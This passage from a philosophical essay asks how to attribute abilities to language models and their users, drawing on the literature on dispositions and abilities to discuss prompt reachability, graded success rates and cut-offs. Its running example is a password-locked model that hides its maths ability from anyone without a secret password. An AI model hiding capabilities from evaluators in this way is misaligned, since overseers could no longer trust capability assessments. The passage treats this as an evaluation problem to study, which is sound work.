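The claim "U is able to do X using M" needs separate evidence because either it or the claim about the model can be true while the other is false. The locked copy can do the maths, but an outsider can't get it to. In the medical study described earlier, the models alone named a relevant condition far more often than the people using them did. Conversely, Harding and Sharadin point out that inexperienced programmers might be able to use a model to create malware that it couldn't create alone. They leave an account of user abilities to other work.

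The distinction also affects how to compare models. HELM, a large benchmark project from 2022, used the same prompting strategy for every model, partly because its creators thought of prompts as user behaviour. Harding and Sharadin object that this justifies standardising prompts for claims about users, but not for claims about models. A prompt may suit one model and hold another back, so a fair comparison of capabilities tests each model under the conditions in which it does best.

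An example from Kittle makes their view more plausible. Mary can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to heavy metal, and Marty only while listening to classical music. Both can memorise a pack of cards, but not under the same conditions. Someone who tested them only at a heavy metal concert would learn who could do it there, which might be all they wanted to know.

### Counting the cases in which something succeeds

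All the analyses of ability so far are yes-or-no. Philosophers have also developed graded accounts, several of which began with *dispositions* such as fragility. The simple account is that a glass is fragile if dropping it would break it. Manley and Wasserman's *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008) raises several problems for accounts like this. One is that they make fragility all-or-nothing, although one glass can be more fragile than another.

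Vetter's *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* details another problem, known as the Achilles' heel. A sturdy concrete block might survive almost anything but shatter if it lands on one particular corner at exactly the right angle and with the right force. Nobody would call it fragile. A crystal glass would still be fragile even if it happened to survive one very specific kind of fall. Manley and Wasserman conclude that something is disposed to break when dropped if it would break in a suitable proportion of the specific ways of dropping it.

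A specific way of dropping the glass corresponds to a specific prompt asking for a solution. The locked copy looks like the concrete block, because only one exact string out of 309 million brings out the maths. The ordinary model is more like the glass, because it responds to many versions of prompt A, and a failure under one strange layout would hardly matter.

An evaluator who adopts this account has to say how much each prompt counts. If every string of ten tokens counts equally, sensible requests are such a tiny share of the total that they hardly affect the proportion. She could count each prompt in proportion to how often a group writes it, but then she is again describing a group of users.

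Vetter raises a further problem that applies to models that sample their outputs. Suppose a plate has a 99 percent chance of breaking in every kind of fall. If "would break" means that it breaks every time, the plate would not break in any of them, so the account wrongly implies that it is not fragile. On the same reading, a prompt that works on 99 percent of runs would not count as one that elicits the capability.

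She considers two repairs. The first sets a minimum chance of breaking in a given kind of fall, and a minimum share of kinds of fall that must reach that chance. The second, which she prefers, counts every complete course of events as a separate case and takes the proportion of cases that end in breaking. For prompts, the first gives the share of prompts that pass the success rule, and the second gives the average success rate over all runs.

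Vetter argues that anyone who wants two cut-offs has to show that the extra complexity explains something. It does for prompts, because the average alone doesn't show whether any user has a prompt that works reliably.

Vetter's other main complaint is about the word "suitable". In an example from Manley and Wasserman, Fred counts as disposed to become violent in the evening if he does so on about a third of evenings. Vetter suggests that a fragile object might break in 70 percent of the cases in which someone drops it. If we counted every possible situation, including those in which it sits safely in a cupboard, it might break in less than 1 percent. A standard that can be almost anything between "sometimes" and "always" is not very informative, and she asks what the proportion should be suitable for.

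The same choice exists for prompts. Suppose one message in a thousand asks the model to solve a maths problem, and it solves 80 percent of these problems. The proportion of messages that lead to a solution is 80 percent if the evaluator counts only maths requests, but 0.08 percent if she counts all messages.

Vetter instead drops the triggering condition and understands dispositions in terms of possibility. *Replies* (Vetter 2020) defends the view of her 2015 book, on which something is fragile if it could easily break, and such possibilities come in degrees. Applied to prompts, the question would be how easily a correct solution could come about. The locked copy could produce one, though not easily. This view comes closest to treating reachability as part of the ability itself, but the evaluator still has to say which circumstances are close enough for a solution to count as coming about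 "easily". An evaluator who used the 0.08 percent figure for this would partly be measuring how often people ask for maths.

Abilities may also need a different treatment from fragility. Vetter (2019) argues in *Are abilities dispositions?* that two leading attempts to identify abilities with dispositions fail as general accounts.

In *Agents' Abilities*, Jaster (2020) rejects both the simple conditional account and the idea behind the orthodox analysis, that an ability is just a restricted kind of possibility. On her *success view*, having an ability means succeeding in a sufficient proportion of possible situations. For abilities to perform actions, she also takes the agent's motivation into account, so never wanting to dance the tango doesn't by itself make someone unable to dance it.

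This view applies most naturally to the user. The relevant situations are those in which she wants to solve a maths problem and uses the model, and the evaluator counts how often she gets a correct solution. In the invented example, that is 28 percent of the time for beginners and 67 percent for skilled users. If we apply the view to the model instead, the relevant situations are presumably those in which it tries, in Harding and Sharadin's sense, and the evaluator counts successes across many prompts, not just the best one.

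### Objections to grading abilities by reachability

The most direct objection is that reachability describes users rather than the model. The imagined model has the same weights whether a beginner or a skilled user types the prompt, but their success rates differ by 39 percentage points. A defender of the measure can reply that an evaluator can test both models with the same group. If that group succeeds far more often with one model, something about the models must explain most of the difference. This is a good reply, but it doesn't establish which model is more capable, because the group may have learned habits that suit one of them.

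The password-locked copy is a harder case because its capability seems to be present but almost impossible to reach. If having an ability required high reachability, the copy would gain the ability to do maths when someone leaked the password, even though its weights had not changed. That is wrong as an account of what the model can do, although it correctly describes what the public can get the model to do.

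But the concrete block also has one exact condition under which it breaks, and we don't call it fragile. The password counts for more than the corner because it unlocks many successes. With it, the model solves at least 80 percent of 200 new problems, and the password's 28 bits are far too few to contain the answers. The proportion of successes is tiny if the evaluator counts across passwords, but high if she fixes the password and counts across problems. The block has no such second dimension along which it breaks reliably.

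The opposite problem is an easy success that shows no ability, as with E, or with a plain question whose answer the model has memorised. Harding and Sharadin imagine Kevin, who seems able to tell Ming vases from forgeries but has only memorised the vases he has seen. He lacks the general ability, although an auctioneer who handles only those vases could sensibly employ him. Requiring successes to be easier to reach doesn't exclude such cases, since anyone could get the memorised answer on the first try. The evaluator has to exclude them first, by changing the problems or testing new ones, and then measure how reachable the remaining successes are.

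Mayr and Vetter, in *Adaptive abilities*, argue that most accounts of ability look only at whether someone succeeds in certain possible situations, and so neglect *adaptivity*, a feature of how people exercise their abilities. For the maths task, an evaluator could alter a problem so that the usual method fails, and check whether the model changes its method. A model that did so would give better evidence of ability than one that solved the same number of routine problems, even if both were equally easy to prompt.

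Another objection is that any cut-off is arbitrary, since there is little reason to count 80 percent as being able to do something but not 79. This is partly answered by the fact that comparisons don't need a cut-off. One glass can be more fragile than another even if nobody can say exactly where fragility begins. Similarly, an evaluator can report that 70 percent of skilled users and 12 percent of beginners write a working prompt without deciding whether either group counts as able to write one.

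When someone has to decide whether a model has an ability, they can choose a cut-off that suits the purpose of the decision. Suppose a developer considers a safeguard worthwhile if it would prevent more than 100 successes a year at some dangerous task. If people attempt the task ten million times a year, the cut-off is one success in 100,000 attempts. If they attempt it 1,000 times a year, it is one in ten. These cut-offs aren't arbitrary, because they follow from the developer's threshold and the number of attempts, but they aren't facts about the model.

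Kittle similarly argues that the speaker's intentions help to settle which conditions an ability claim covers. A lieutenant who asks whether a bridge can hold soldiers marching in step is asking about unusual conditions, so normal ones are irrelevant. An evaluator should therefore write down who wants to know and why, and choose the cut-off before seeing the results.

### Whether a graded condition answers Lehrer

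Lehrer objected that someone might succeed if she tried and yet be unable to try. Philosophers have responded by adding a condition about trying. Roderick Chisholm required, roughly, that nothing make it causally impossible for the person to try. Kittle replies with the case of Kasumi, who unknowingly has a 0.01 percent chance of getting a phone call about a prize in five minutes. Nothing rules out the call, and if she got it and tried to claim the prize, she would win it. Still, claiming the prize isn't within her power now.

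Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2017) instead require that the action be practically available, which usually means the person could reasonably decide to do it. But Kittle points out that someone with Lehrer's aversion to red candy might not know he has it. He could decide to take a piece and still be unable to try.

Kittle thinks every such repair faces a dilemma. If the added condition doesn't fully capture what it is to be able to try, new counterexamples will appear. If it does, it is already an account of being able to act, because on these views trying is just acting. The "if she tried" part is then redundant.

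A graded condition replaces "is able to try" with a probability:

$$\Pr[\text{tries and succeeds}]=\Pr[\text{tries}]\times\Pr[\text{succeeds}\mid\text{tries}]$$

For Kasumi, the first factor is at most 0.0001. Maisy, who doesn't know the safe's combination, has a one in ten billion chance of dialling the right ten digits in one attempt. An outsider who guesses once at the password D has a one in 309 million chance of being right. Any sensible cut-off excludes all three, but Chisholm's condition does not.

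Between the extremes, the objection does only move to the cut-off. If 30 percent of a group's members would find the prompt, whether a typical member is able to find it depends on whether 30 percent is enough. Kittle's dilemma also remains, since an evaluator can calculate the left side of the equation by counting successful attempts, without using the conditional on the right. The two factors are still worth reporting separately. If people rarely find a prompt that always works, the developer could add it to the product's instructions, but if they always find the best prompt and it rarely works, only a better model will help.

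A prompt can also have a low probability because people don't want to type it, even though they easily could. To measure ability, the evaluator therefore has to look only at people who are trying to get the task done, which brings back the condition "if they try". Lehrer could then ask whether a given person is able to try. For most maths problems this isn't a serious worry, because almost anyone can decide to ask a model for help. They may not know the right prompt, and the measure counts that as a failure.

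Harding and Sharadin consider training so effective that a model never tries to produce hate speech under any prompt. "If it tried, it would succeed" may still be true of this model, even though it seems natural to say that the training has removed the ability. They aren't sure that the sentence has a definite truth value here, and they suggest practical availability as a possible fix. The procedure for evaluating models has a similar problem. If a model never tries, there are no attempts to score, and "it succeeded on every attempt" is trivially true.

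Jaster includes an existential requirement to deal with cases of impeded intentions. For models, the corresponding requirement would be at least some attempts, and in practice an evaluator needs enough of them to estimate a success rate. But the evaluator shouldn't require frequent attempts to conclude that the model has a capability. A model that refuses 999 requests in 1,000 and answers the other one expertly probably has the skill. How often it tries is a separate figure, which Harding and Sharadin recommend reporting when the question is what a model will do in practice.

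### One number or several

One argument for a single measure is that someone eventually has to decide whether to release a model, and that decision needs one answer. A report with seven measures lets a developer emphasise the most convenient one. For example, the password lock looks like excellent protection when measured by how hard the password is to guess, but like almost none when measured by the password's length. Length, surprisal and perplexity are mostly clues to whether people will get the model to do the task, so they add little if the evaluator can measure that directly. A score like $R(G,b,r)$ has a plain meaning and needs no price per bit. If the evaluator fixes the group, the budget and the success rate before testing, nobody can adjust them later to get a better result.

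The case for several measures is that any single score goes out of date, and nobody can update it without knowing what went into it. Suppose that a report gives only the beginners' score of 12 percent, and that someone then posts the invented prompt C on a forum that most beginners read. The score might rise to more than 50 percent, but a reader who knows only the old number can't tell. A reader who also knows C's success rate and its two costs can see that the old score is badly out of date. A single score can also hide differences between groups of users. If half of a product's users are like the invented beginners, who score 12 percent, and half are like the skilled users, who score 70 percent, the combined score of 41 percent describes neither group.

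The single score seems better for a decision with a known purpose. A published report has readers with different purposes, so it should give the separate figures, which readers couldn't recover from the single score. Each reader can then use the figures to estimate the score they need.

Even then, the claim about the model and the claim about its users need separate sentences. If the imagined model's answers change as they should when the problems change, its results with prompt A support "the model can solve problems of this kind". The user figures support "70 percent of skilled users and 12 percent of beginners can get it to do so reliably with one message". For the locked copy, the evaluator could write that the model can solve the problems, but that outsiders can't get it to solve them without the password.
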